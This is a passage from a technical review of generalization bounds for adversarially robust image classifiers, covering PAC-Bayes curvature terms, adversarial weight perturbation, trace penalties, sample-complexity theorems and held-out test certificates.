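Giving the posterior the prior's variance in every direction produces the same formula. Since $\ln(1+x)\le x$, replacing the logarithm with $x$ cannot make the bound too small, but it can make it very loose. With $\lambda = 50{,}000$ and $s_P^2 = 0.001$, a direction of curvature 10 has $x = 500$ and $\ln(1+x) = 6.2$, so it contributes 80 times as much through the trace as through the logarithm. Wang and colleagues describe the error as of order $s_P^4$, but its coefficient grows with $\lambda$, which researchers often choose in proportion to $n$.

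### Where the guarantee ends

The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for the adversarial loss, but several later steps are approximations. The Taylor expansion omits higher-order terms, which may be positive. Xu and Zhang keep their theorem correct by including a remainder, but they omit it from their measurements.

The remainder is harder to ignore with an adversary, because the worst-case loss has a kink wherever the worst perturbation changes. For example, one perturbation might give a loss of 1 regardless of a certain weight, while another gives $1+10u$ when that weight changes by $u$. Just below $u=0$, the worst-case loss is 1 and its first and second derivatives are zero, so the expansion predicts that noise does no harm. But Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise the average loss by about 0.4.

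Researchers also estimate the Hessian with the perturbations held fixed, typically at those found by PGD. This can underestimate the curvature of the worst-case loss even if PGD finds the true maximum. When the weights move away from $w$, the adversary can switch to a better perturbation, so the worst-case loss is at least the loss under the old one. The two losses are equal at $w$, so the worst-case loss curves upwards at least as much.

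Cross-entropy is unbounded, so it must be clipped or used with a version of the theorem that allows unbounded losses with light tails. The Hessian's size is a greater obstacle, because computing the full matrix is infeasible for a network with millions of weights. The methods therefore use only one layer or a few eigenvalues.

The formula can still serve as a training objective. One could train with an approximate objective and compute a valid bound afterwards, as with the certificates of Mustafa and colleagues. The studies of curvature instead evaluate their methods by accuracy under attack.

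### Adversarial weight perturbation

Wu and colleagues first checked whether networks with a smaller robust gap have a flatter loss surface. They moved the trained weights along random directions, scaled to the size of each filter, and ran a new PGD attack at every point. Earlier studies had not found this relationship, but they had reused attacks made for the original weights, which underestimate the loss elsewhere. With new attacks, the loss surface stayed flat until epoch 103, when test accuracy under attack peaked, and then became sharper as the gap grew. Across five training methods, those with a smaller gap also had a flatter surface.

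Their method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), trains the network to withstand the worst small change to its weights as well as to its inputs:

1. Run PGD to find perturbed images for the current weights.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights that raises the loss on the whole batch, with the change in each layer limited to a small fraction of that layer's norm, typically 1%.
3. Compute the gradient at the perturbed weights and apply the resulting update to the original ones.

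The second step needs the whole batch because all images share the same weights, whereas each image has its own input perturbation.

AWP replaces the average over weight noise in the PAC-Bayes bound with a maximum. Wang and colleagues call this connection loose, and a comparison of noise sizes supports that description. Random noise with 1% of a layer's norm has a standard deviation of about 1% of a typical weight. For weights around 0.02, that is 0.0002, compared with roughly 0.01 in the CIFAR-10 certificates of Mustafa and colleagues. If the posterior's centre stayed the same distance from the prior's, reducing both standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.0002 would make the KL term 2,500 times as large.

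AWP also differs from random weight perturbation in that it mainly penalises the sharpest directions of the loss. Near a minimum, the worst weight perturbation of length $\rho$ raises the loss by about $\frac12\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, while a random one of the same length raises it by about $\frac12\rho^2$ times the average eigenvalue.

AWP substantially improves accuracy on the networks for which Wu and colleagues designed it. Jin and colleagues added it to TRADES on CIFAR-10 and tested the trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. Accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.7% for a ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% for a larger WideResNet.

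### Penalising the trace

Wang and colleagues minimise the trace directly, but only for the last layer, where it has a simple formula. If $f(x')$ is the feature vector that enters the last layer for a perturbed image $x'$, and $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, the image contributes

$$\lVert f(x')\rVert^2\sum_c p_c(1-p_c).$$

The penalty is small when the feature vector has a small norm or the prediction is confident. With ten classes, the sum is 0.9 for a uniform prediction and 0.02 when one class has probability 0.99. The trace does not depend on the true label, so it is also low for a confident wrong prediction, which only the ordinary loss discourages.

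Wang and colleagues justify the restriction to one layer by proving an inequality between the curvature terms of successive layers in a ReLU network. The largest term in one layer is at most the largest term in the layer above times a squared norm of the weights between them. These factors multiply across layers, so the bound can become weak in a deep network. However, in a three-layer network on a toy dataset of 500 points, penalising only the last layer reduced the full trace almost as much as penalising every layer.

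They also compared the methods on vision transformers pre-trained on a large image collection. The table gives accuracy under two of the attacks from AutoAttack, with each method added to plain adversarial training. The $\ell_\infty$ radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. ViT-L is the larger network. Wang and colleagues measured memory and speed separately, on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ViT-L | ImageNet, ViT-B | ImageNet, ViT-L | Memory per chip | Images per second per chip |
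|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 60.8% | 39.0% | 44.1% | 5.0 GB | 5.5 |
| AWP | 62.4% | 39.5% | 44.0% | 6.8 GB | 3.7 |
| S2O | 60.2% | 39.0% | 46.2% | 8.0 GB | 5.2 |
| Trace penalty | 61.7% | 42.2% | 48.8% | 5.0 GB | 5.2 |

On CIFAR-10 the differences are close to the sampling error of about half a point. On ImageNet the trace penalty gained 3 to 5 points with almost no extra computation, while AWP gained little or nothing. With TRADES on the larger network, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 40.9% to 48.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.8% to 70.1%. These results are for test accuracy, so they do not establish that a smaller robust gap caused the gains, which could also come from a better fit to the training images.

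### Second-order weight statistics

For second-order statistics optimization (S2O), Jin and colleagues start from the norm-based bound of Xiao and colleagues and let the noise in different weights be correlated. The complexity term then includes the spectral norms of matrices related to $\mathbf R_l$, the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$, as well as $-\sum_l\ln\det\mathbf R_l$. They conclude that reducing these correlations tightens the bound.

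The conclusion is true of the formula but has little bearing on the trained network, because the noise exists only in the proof, and whoever writes the proof can choose its distribution. Both new quantities are smallest when the noise is independent, as the earlier proof assumed. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use independent noise in the proof, but it does not show that some trained networks generalise better because their weights are less correlated.

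Jin and colleagues estimate weight correlations from the curvature of the loss, using the Laplace approximation, which treats the inverse Hessian as the covariance of the weights. For each layer, they factor the Hessian into one part that depends on the layer's inputs and another that depends on the loss. The penalty uses only the first part, and only for the last layer, so in practice it discourages statistical dependence among the features used for the final prediction.

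S2O raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 52.8% to 55.1% under PGD and from 47.1% to 48.3% under AutoAttack, but increased training time by about 19%. Combining S2O with TRADES and AWP raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.7% to 52.4% for the ResNet-18 but lowered it from 56.2% to 55.9% for the WideResNet.

### Following the bound through training

Xu and Zhang use the curvature bound to explain when robust overfitting begins. Their posterior is the distribution of weights that training itself produces. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum computes each gradient on a random batch of images, so repeated runs reach different weights. With learning rate $a$, momentum $b$ and batch noise $\xi_t$, each step updates a velocity $v_t$ and then the weights:

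$$v_{t+1} = b\,v_t + \nabla\hat L_r(w_t) + \xi_t,\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - a\,v_{t+1}.$$

Close to a reference point, Xu and Zhang approximate the loss by a quadratic, which makes the gradient linear in the weights. They also assume that the batch noise and the Hessian have the same eigenvectors. Each direction then follows its own linear system with two variables, position and velocity. If $g_i$ is the variance of the gradient noise in direction $i$, the weights settle into a steady state with variance

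$$s_i^2 = \frac{a}{1-b}\cdot\frac{g_i}{h_i\big(2-\frac{a h_i}{1+b}\big)}.$$

A steady state exists only if $h_i$ is positive and below $2(1+b)/a$. With $b=0.9$, the upper limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 380 at 0.01, so a high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions. To model the period just after the learning rate changes, Xu and Zhang iterate the linear systems from the old steady state.

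They applied this analysis to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, estimating the 20 largest eigenvalues and the matching noise variances at every epoch. The learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. In their account, the first reduction makes the posterior contract sharply, which lowers the curvature term $\frac12\sum_i h_is_i^2$. This drop coincides with the sudden improvement in test error. The lower learning rate, they argue, then lets training enter sharper regions. Between epochs 100 and 150 the largest eigenvalues grew by a factor of 4 and the noise variances by a factor of 2. The curvature term rose again, along with the test error. In ordinary training, both quantities instead fell to nearly zero after the second reduction.

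AWP limited both the eigenvalues and the noise, which is consistent with its smaller robust gap. But its training loss stayed high, and the terms for the distance between the posterior mean and the reference point gradually grew. Xu and Zhang suggest that AWP penalises curvature too strongly, including in directions that the network needs for robust features. They propose a more selective penalty but do not test one.

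The timing of these changes is informative, but the bound explains less than Xu and Zhang suggest. By the steady-state formula,

$$h_is_i^2 = \frac{a}{1-b}\cdot\frac{g_i}{2-\frac{a h_i}{1+b}},$$

so the curvature matters only through the last denominator. If an eigenvalue rises from 10% to 40% of the stability limit, the curvature term grows by a factor of 1.5, and a doubling of the noise doubles it. Much of the growth may therefore come from noisier gradients.

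A more basic difficulty is that the curvature term is part of the posterior's average training loss. The training loss measured at any epoch comes from weights drawn from this posterior, so it already includes the curvature term, and it keeps falling during robust overfitting. In the bound, only the KL term and terms that do not depend on the posterior account for the gap between training and test loss. Xu and Zhang found that the main part of the KL term, measured over the 20 sharpest directions, stayed roughly constant between changes in learning rate.

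Xu and Zhang's restriction to 20 directions also matters. With their choice of $\lambda = \sqrt{50{,}000}\approx 224$, a tenfold fall in variance adds about 0.005 per direction to the bound through the logarithm in the KL term. The total is 0.1 for 20 directions, but it would exceed 50,000 if the variance fell tenfold for all of the roughly 11 million weights. Variance falls slowly in flat directions, so the real increase is probably smaller. Xu and Zhang present the 20-direction sums as indicators of trends, not as values of the bound.

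They also argue that adversarial training must increase curvature. For small $\ell_2$ perturbations, the adversarial loss is approximately the clean loss plus $r$ times the length of the input gradient, and the second derivatives of that length include a term that is never negative. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which their experiments use, the corresponding term vanishes unless some coordinate of the input gradient is exactly zero. This argument therefore does not explain the high curvature they measured.

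### Flatness as a predictor of the robust gap

Kim, Park and colleagues tested many proposed measures in a large study, *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023). According to Xu and Zhang's summary, no single measure is a universally reliable indicator of robust generalization. Spectral norms also have a mixed record as predictors.

Curvature alone cannot be a universal measure of the robust gap, because it depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged, but it divides the first layer's contribution to the Hessian trace by 100 and multiplies the second's by 100. If the two contributions were equal before, their sum grows by a factor of about 50 while the robust gap stays the same. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling their weight changes to the size of the weights.

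The relationship can fail even without such rescaling. Xu and Zhang trained networks with batches of 64, 128 and 256 images. The eigenvalues were fairly similar across batch sizes, but robust test performance declined more late in training with larger batches. Larger batches also had much less gradient noise, which should have lowered the curvature term. Xu and Zhang attribute this decline to the KL term, although their main account of robust overfitting relies on the curvature term.

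The correlation that Wu and colleagues found also may not mean that sharpness causes the generalization gap. Both increase as training continues and the network fits the training images more closely, so both could result from the closer fit. Early stopping gave the flattest loss surface and the smallest gap of their five methods, but not the best test accuracy, because its training accuracy under attack was only about 60%.

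Jin and colleagues' results for different strengths of the S2O penalty on a ResNet-18 show a similar pattern:

| Penalty strength | Training accuracy, PGD | Test accuracy, PGD | Gap in points | Test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.3% | 52.8% | 9.6 | 47.1% |
| 0.1 | 61.5% | 55.1% | 6.4 | 48.3% |
| 0.3 | 59.4% | 54.2% | 5.1 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.4% | 52.9% | 5.5 | 46.7% |

The gap is smallest at a penalty strength of 0.3, where two thirds of the reduction comes from lower training accuracy. At that setting, the network is less accurate under AutoAttack than the one trained without the penalty.

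## Why the robust generalization gap is harder to certify

A certificate for adversarial risk can be high because the network does much worse on new images than on its training images, or because the bound is far above the true risk. An adversary makes both problems worse, for different reasons.

The true gap is large on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network that fitted the training images almost perfectly under PGD. Its test accuracy was about 87% without an attack and 47% under one. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that later methods reach a robust accuracy of about 80% on training images and 60% on test images, still a gap of 20 points.

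No valid bound can hide such a gap. If a posterior makes no training errors and has a risk of $R$, the PAC-Bayes-kl inequality becomes $\ln\frac{1}{1-R} \le c$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) \ge n\ln\frac{1}{1-R} - \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}.$$

With 50,000 training images and a risk of 53%, the KL term for any prior fixed in advance must be at least 37,700, with probability at least $1-\delta$. A data-dependent prior avoids this large KL term, but the 53% then appears as the observed error on the images reserved for the bound, and inverting the kl adds further percentage points.

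### Gaussian classes and the square root of the dimension

Schmidt and colleagues asked whether the training set might be too small. They studied two equally common classes, labelled $y = \pm1$, in $d$ dimensions. An input $x$ is $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$ in every coordinate, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt d$. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to $r$.

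The following results assume that $\nu$ grows no faster than a small constant times $d^{1/4}$. A linear classifier with weight vector $yx$, computed from a single example, then has a clean error of at most 1% with high probability. For an adversarial risk of 1%, averaging $yx$ over a constant times $r^2\sqrt d$ examples is enough. With fewer than a constant times $r^2\sqrt d/\ln d$ examples, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing. At a fixed radius, robust learning therefore needs about $\sqrt d$ times as much data, up to a logarithmic factor.

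The lower bound assumes that $\theta$ comes from a standard Gaussian distribution. Given the examples, the best estimate of $\theta$ is a vector $\mu$, and new inputs from the two classes are Gaussian around $\mu$ and $-\mu$. With few examples, all coordinates of $\mu$ are small. If none exceeds $r$ in absolute value, the adversary can center both classes at the origin, where they look identical and every classifier errs half the time.

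For the averaging rule, the difficulty comes from noise in the learned weights. Most of this noise cancels in the clean score $w^\top x$, which sums over all coordinates. But the attacker can shift the score by $r\lVert w\rVert_1$, the radius times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise makes that sum larger.

Suppose the input is the size of a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, $\nu = 4.83$, and $r = 0.25$. Learning from one example gives a clean error of about 1% and an adversarial risk of nearly 50%. Learning from five examples reduces the adversarial risk to about 0.6%. This fivefold increase in examples is much smaller than $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ because the radius is small and enters as $r^2$. The constants in the paper's lower bound on the number of examples are too weak to establish even a fivefold increase. At $r = 0.25$, with $\nu$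 chosen to keep the one-example clean error at 1%, the bound stays below one example until the input has about 26 million dimensions.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1, and the noise flips some of the signs. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can learn from a single example. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues needed far fewer of them for robust training when they added a thresholding layer. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

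The additional data need not have labels. For the Gaussian model, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones suffice.

### Fitting robustly and generalizing robustly need different network sizes

Even with unlimited data, a network may be too small to represent a robust classifier. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, consider two classes that stay a fixed distance apart, with a perturbation radius smaller than half that distance. Labeling each point by the nearer class then gives a perfectly robust classifier, but it is difficult to represent this classifier with a ReLU network.

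A network with about $nd$ weights, up to logarithmic factors, can robustly fit $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ if the perturbation radius $r$ is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 150 million. A network may need a number of weights that grows exponentially with $d$ to have low adversarial risk on new data, even for some distributions that a linear classifier separates perfectly. In those cases the linear boundary must pass within $r$ of many inputs, so a robust boundary has to bend around them.

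If the data lie on a $k_0$-dimensional surface inside the larger space, the required network size is exponential in $k_0$ instead of $d$. Many researchers believe natural images have such a structure, but nobody knows $k_0$ precisely enough to calculate a network size from the theorem.

Li and colleagues conjecture that limited expressive power, not poor training algorithms, causes the observed loss of robust test accuracy. They prove that hard distributions exist, but not that CIFAR-10 is one of them. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) offers a related explanation, in which a network that minimises clean training error learns simple features that are easy to fit instead of more complex robust ones.

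### Robust learning in classes of finite VC dimension

Another question in learning theory is how many training examples are enough for every possible data distribution. The answer depends on the VC dimension of a class of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For clean error, picking the classifier in the class with the fewest training errors works whenever this dimension is finite. Adversarial training approximates the robust version of this rule, which picks the classifier with the fewest adversarial training errors.

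In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. A proper learner must output a member of the class.

A small version of the construction has 300 images, all labeled positive, whose perturbation balls do not overlap. For every choice of 100 images, the class contains a classifier that errs at one point in each of those 100 balls and nowhere else. No two classifiers share an error point, so the VC dimension is 1. Suppose the data are drawn uniformly from 200 of the images. The classifier that errs only in the balls of the other 100 is perfectly robust on this data. But 100 training examples are not enough to identify which of the unseen images belong to the data, so any classifier the learner picks from the class will fail on at least 50 of the 200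 on average, an adversarial risk of at least 25%. The full proof combines infinitely many such families to rule out learning at any sample size.

A majority vote over any three members solves the problem, since at most one of them errs at any point. The vote is an improper solution because it is not in the class. PAC-Bayes certificates for the informed risk cannot reflect this success. Any posterior over the class that a learner chooses from 100 examples has an informed risk of at least 25% on average, so doubling that risk to bound the vote's risk gives at best 50%, even though the vote never errs.

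Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner exists for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of perturbations. As the thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) notes, the number of examples in this result is sometimes exponential in the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed the exponential cost. If some member of the class has zero adversarial risk, their learner reaches an adversarial risk of $t$ with

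$$O\left(\frac{\mathrm{VC}+\ln(1/\delta)}{t}\right)$$

examples. If no member is perfect, $t^2$ replaces $t$, and the learner comes within $t$ of the best member. Both rates match those for clean error up to constant factors. Omar Montasser independently obtained the first rate slightly earlier.

The learner of Hanneke and Shaeiri applies the robust rule to every subset of the training examples and combines the resulting classifiers by an equally weighted vote, which is equivalent to keeping each example with probability 1/2. In the perfect case, a classifier trained on an example cannot fail on any perturbation of it. A classifier can therefore fail on many training examples only if its subset left all of them out, which few subsets do. From this, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that if each example is removed in turn and the learner is trained on the rest, the number of removed examples on which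 the vote fails is at most 60 times the VC dimension, however large the sample is.

This result is consistent with the extra $\sqrt d$ for Gaussian classes, because the VC rate applies even to the hardest distribution, while Schmidt and colleagues chose one on which clean learning needs unusually few examples. For linear classifiers on 3,072 inputs, which have a VC dimension of about 3,072, the VC rate is of the order of 300,000 examples at an error of 1%. The one and five examples in the Gaussian calculation are both far below that number.

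None of these theorems determines how much of the gap on real images comes from too little data, too small a network or the training method. Images are not Gaussian clusters, the result on network size concerns worst-case distributions, and the VC dimension of a modern network is too large for the optimal rates to be informative. Schmidt and colleagues found some experimental support for the data explanation on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, where clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than adversarial accuracy did. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting over networks trained on random subsets might also reduce robust overfitting, but they have not tested this.

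### Weight noise gives the attacker more to exploit

Other difficulties come from the PAC-Bayes method itself, which needs a posterior full of robust networks. Mustafa and colleagues prove that noise in the weights works against this even in a linear classifier. They use the hinge loss $\phi(-y\,w^\top x)$ with $\phi(t) = \max(0,t)$, which is zero for a correct prediction and grows in proportion to the score of a wrong one. (The usual hinge loss also penalises correct predictions with a small margin.)

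An attack of length $r$ can shift a linear score by $r\lVert w\rVert$, so the worst-case loss is $\phi(r\lVert w\rVert - y\,w^\top x)$. Now add Gaussian noise $u$ with standard deviation $s$ to every weight. Since $\phi$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_u\,\phi\big(r\lVert w+u\rVert - y(w+u)^\top x\big) \;\ge\; \phi\big(r\,\mathbb{E}_u\lVert w+u\rVert - y\,w^\top x\big).$$

The noise has mean zero, so it disappears from the last term. But the norm is convex, so $\mathbb{E}_u\lVert w+u\rVert$ is greater than $\lVert w\rVert$, and the right-hand side is at least the worst-case loss without noise. In $d$ dimensions, the typical length of $w+u$ is about $\sqrt{\lVert w\rVert^2 + ds^2}$. Almost all the noise is perpendicular to any given input and barely affects its clean score, but the attacker can use every direction.

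Mustafa and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the increase in six or more dimensions. The formula is unreliable because it turns negative below 16 dimensions and they miscount a fourth moment in deriving it. The proposition holds without the formula, since Jensen's inequality proves that the loss increases. The 0-1 loss in the certificates is not convex, so noise can occasionally lower the adversarial error by correcting an example that the original weights misclassified.

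### Too little noise or too much

The KL term pulls in the other direction, since it is proportional to $1/s^2$ when the centres of the prior and posterior stay fixed. To see the conflict in numbers, take a linear classifier on inputs with 784 dimensions and a weight vector of length 1. Every image has length 9 and lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance of 1. Without weight noise, the classifier makes no clean errors and no adversarial errors at $r = 0.5$. The prior is centred at zero, so the KL term is $1/(2s^2)$. With $n = 30{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the inverse kl gives these bounds:

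| Weight noise $s$ | KL term | Clean error | Clean bound | Adversarial error | Adversarial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.0% | 15.4% | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.02 | 1,250 | 0.0% | 4.1% | 0.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.03 | 556 | 0.0% | 1.9% | 9.9% | 16.7% |
| 0.05 | 200 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 37.8% | 43.6% |
| 0.10 | 50 | 13.3% | 15.6% | 70.6% | 73.4% |

The best clean bound is about 1.7%, at $s = 0.035$. At that noise level the adversarial error is well above 10%, so an adversarial certificate has to use less noise, which makes the KL term larger. The best adversarial bound is 6.3%, at $s = 0.018$. The true generalization gap is zero throughout, because all images are equally far from the boundary.

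The conflict gets worse in higher dimensions. With 3,072 input dimensions and the same distances and lengths, the adversarial error at $s = 0.02$ rises from 0.9% to 7.9%, while the clean error and the KL term stay the same.

Norm-based bounds face a harsher version of this trade-off, because their noise must leave the scores almost unchanged on every possible input. Mustafa and colleagues point out that the bound for a Gibbs classifier has $1/s$ where norm-based bounds have a product of spectral norms. The learner can then choose $s$ based on the measured error of noisy networks. Mustafa and colleagues also suggest that averaging the risk over noisy weights may be the main reason bounds for stochastic networks can be non-vacuous.

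### How input smoothing helps

Randomized smoothing limits what the attacker can gain from longer weight vectors, because a perturbation of length $r$ lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_y)$ by at most $r/\sigma$ whatever the weights are, where $p_y$ is again the probability of the correct label under input noise. Weight noise can therefore eliminate a certificate only by making the network less accurate on noisy images.

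Weight noise can often lower $p_y$ somewhat without losing the certificate. At $\sigma = r = 0.5$, a certificate requires $p_y$ to exceed 84.1%. If weight noise lowers $p_y$ from 99% to 90%, the certified radius falls from 1.16 to 0.64, which is still above $r$, so the image still counts as robust. The posterior can therefore be fairly wide if training has made the network tolerate both weight and input noise. The comparison of smoothed and unsmoothed networks on CIFAR-10 agrees with this, though its unsmoothed networks were deterministic.

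Smoothing does not help the linear classifier in the proposition. Symmetric input noise does not move a linear decision boundary, and the smoothing formula returns $y\,w^\top x/\lVert w\rVert$, the exact distance to that boundary. Weight noise shrinks this distance as before. The proposition therefore illustrates the problem but not the remedy, which depends on the network being much more sensitive near the data than its behaviour under random noise would suggest.

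### How far the uniform-convergence critique reaches

According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, all guarantees of robust generalization before the 2019 result relied on uniform convergence, which bounds the gap for every classifier in a set at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that this approach can fail even when the set contains only classifiers that gradient descent would produce.

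Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured norms that also appear in the robust bounds. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST with one example per gradient step and varied the number of training examples, $n$. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, but the product of spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the norm-based bounds of Neyshabur and Bartlett grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data divides the error by 2.7 and multiplies the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds scaled better with $n$ when the batches were larger.

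They also prove a failure for a linear classifier trained on $n$ examples. Each input has a few signal coordinates, equal to $2y\mathbf u$ for a fixed vector $\mathbf u$ of length $1/\sqrt n$, and a very large number of noise coordinates, which form a vector $\mathbf z$ of length about $\sqrt{32}$. One pass of gradient descent from zero gives weights of $2n\mathbf u$ on the signal and $\sum_i y_i\mathbf z_i$ on the noise. On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the correct score and the noise adds almost nothing, because new noise is nearly perpendicular to the training noise. On a training example, the example's own noise adds about 32 more to the correct score.

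Reversing the noise of every training example changes the score to $4 - 32 = -28$, so the classifier misclassifies every example. This altered dataset is as likely as the original. A uniform convergence bound must hold for nearly all datasets and for the classifiers learned from each, so it has to allow for an error of 100% on a classifier whose true risk is almost zero.

An adversary changes the conclusion. The weight vector has length $6\sqrt n$, so an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length $r$ can lower a score by $6r\sqrt n$. There are two relevant ranges:

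- For $r$ below $2/(3\sqrt n)$, new examples keep a positive score under attack. The adversarial risk is almost zero, uniform convergence still gives a vacuous bound, and the critique applies unchanged.
- For $r$ between $2/(3\sqrt n)$ and $2/\sqrt n$, the attack succeeds on almost every new example, but training examples start from a score of 36 and remain correct. The robust generalization gap is close to 100%, so a vacuous bound is accurate.

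In the second range, which runs from 0.0067 to 0.02 with 10,000 examples, a classifier using only the signal coordinates would be robust, but gradient descent on clean data does not find a robust classifier. The attacker exploits the same noise in the weights that was harmless for clean error. A large bound on the robust gap is therefore weaker evidence against the bounding method than a large bound on the clean gap.

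Nagarajan and Kolter's critique applies to PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network, including the norm-based bounds, because the standard ways of removing the weight noise result in a two-sided bound. They prove that one common method cannot give a bound below about 0.22 in their linear example, and that the margin method behind the spectral bounds has a similar limit. Robust norm-based bounds have the same problem because, for the same weights and margin, they are never smaller than their clean versions.

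Nagarajan and Kolter's result on the failure of uniform convergence does not cover the certificates of Mustafa and colleagues, which concern a Gibbs classifier trained with an explicit KL penalty. Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularization. They also conjecture that random weights may suppress the small fluctuations in the decision boundary that cause the failure.

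### Extra factors in adversarial Rademacher bounds

Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of losses can match random signs on the training examples, gives another uniform convergence bound. For linear classifiers, the adversary adds a term proportional to the norm of the weights. Deep networks were harder because proofs for clean error handle one layer at a time and treat that layer's inputs as fixed, whereas an adversary chooses inputs that depend on the whole network.

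Xiao, Fan and colleagues give the first bound for deep networks with the true adversarial loss. For $D$ layers of width at most $H$, with Frobenius norms at most $M_i$ and inputs of length at most $B$, it is of order

$$\frac{(B+r)\,H\sqrt{D\ln D}\;\prod_{i=1}^D M_i}{\sqrt n}.$$

An early bound of the same type on clean risk has $B$ where the spectral PAC-Bayes bound for adversarial risk has $B+r$, and $2^D$ where it has $H\sqrt{D\ln D}$. With 16 layers of width 512, $2^D$ is about 65,500 and $H\sqrt{D\ln D}$ is about 3,400, so the adversary is not the main source of looseness. For typical networks, the product of norms is much larger than either factor. A 2022 bound based on covering numbers, which count the representative networks needed to approximate a whole class, has the input dimension in place of the adversarial PAC-Bayes bound's width.

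*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds only the difference between adversarial and clean Rademacher complexity, using the rate at which the loss can grow as an input moves. The bound does not depend explicitly on network width, depth or the diameter of the data, and in classification experiments the difference did not grow sharply with width, depth or data dimension. The clean complexity must still be small for the resulting bound on adversarial complexity to be useful.

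## Robust certificates compared with a held-out test set

The robust generalization gap is hard to bound because the bound uses the same images that were used to train the network. A held-out test set avoids this problem. A developer trains a network by any method, fixes its weights, and runs a pointwise certifier on images not used in training. An image counts as a failure if the network mislabels it or the certifier cannot prove robustness within radius $r$.

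For fixed weights, the test images are independent trials with the same probability of failure, and that probability is at least the adversarial risk. If $k$ of $n$ images fail, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the adversarial risk is at most

$$\sup\Big\{p : \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i} \ge \delta\Big\}.$$

For a test set with $k$ failures, the binomial limit is the highest failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least $\delta$. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) describes this limit as tight among test-set bounds for the 0-1 loss. With 10,000 images, 3,000 failures and $\delta = 0.01$, the limit is 31.1%. It involves no KL term, prior or randomness in the weights. If the certifier is randomized smoothing with an error probability of 0.001 per image, a few failures can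 be falsely certified as robust, and the limit rises to 31.2%.

A held-out test also takes much less computation. Certifying 10,000 images with 10,100 noise draws each takes 101 million forward passes, while the CIFAR-10 certificate of Mustafa and colleagues, which covers 300 weight vectors, takes 45 billion. The binomial limit also works for a Gibbs classifier, as long as the tester draws new weights for every image.

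### What held-out images cost

Images held out for testing can't be used for training. Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, note that practitioners typically reserve 10% to 35% of their data for testing. CIFAR-10 already sets aside 10,000 test images, so using them takes nothing from the training set. With a small dataset, holding out fewer images leaves more for training but loosens the limit on the failure rate. If the network fails on 30% of the test images, the 99% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 33.5% with 1,000 test images and about 42% with 100. Withholding images may also hurt robust training more than ordinary training, since robust classifiers often need more data.

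Reusing a test set also weakens its guarantee. The limit holds for a network that the developer fixed before looking at the test results. Someone who certifies 100 networks and keeps the best one has to replace $\delta$ with $\delta/100$, which raises the limit from 31.1% to 31.7%. The increase is small, but this correction only covers a list of networks fixed in advance. A developer who keeps adjusting the network in response to its test results needs a fresh test set for each version. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, so it stays valid however many posteriors the developer tries on the same data.

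### Comparisons on clean error

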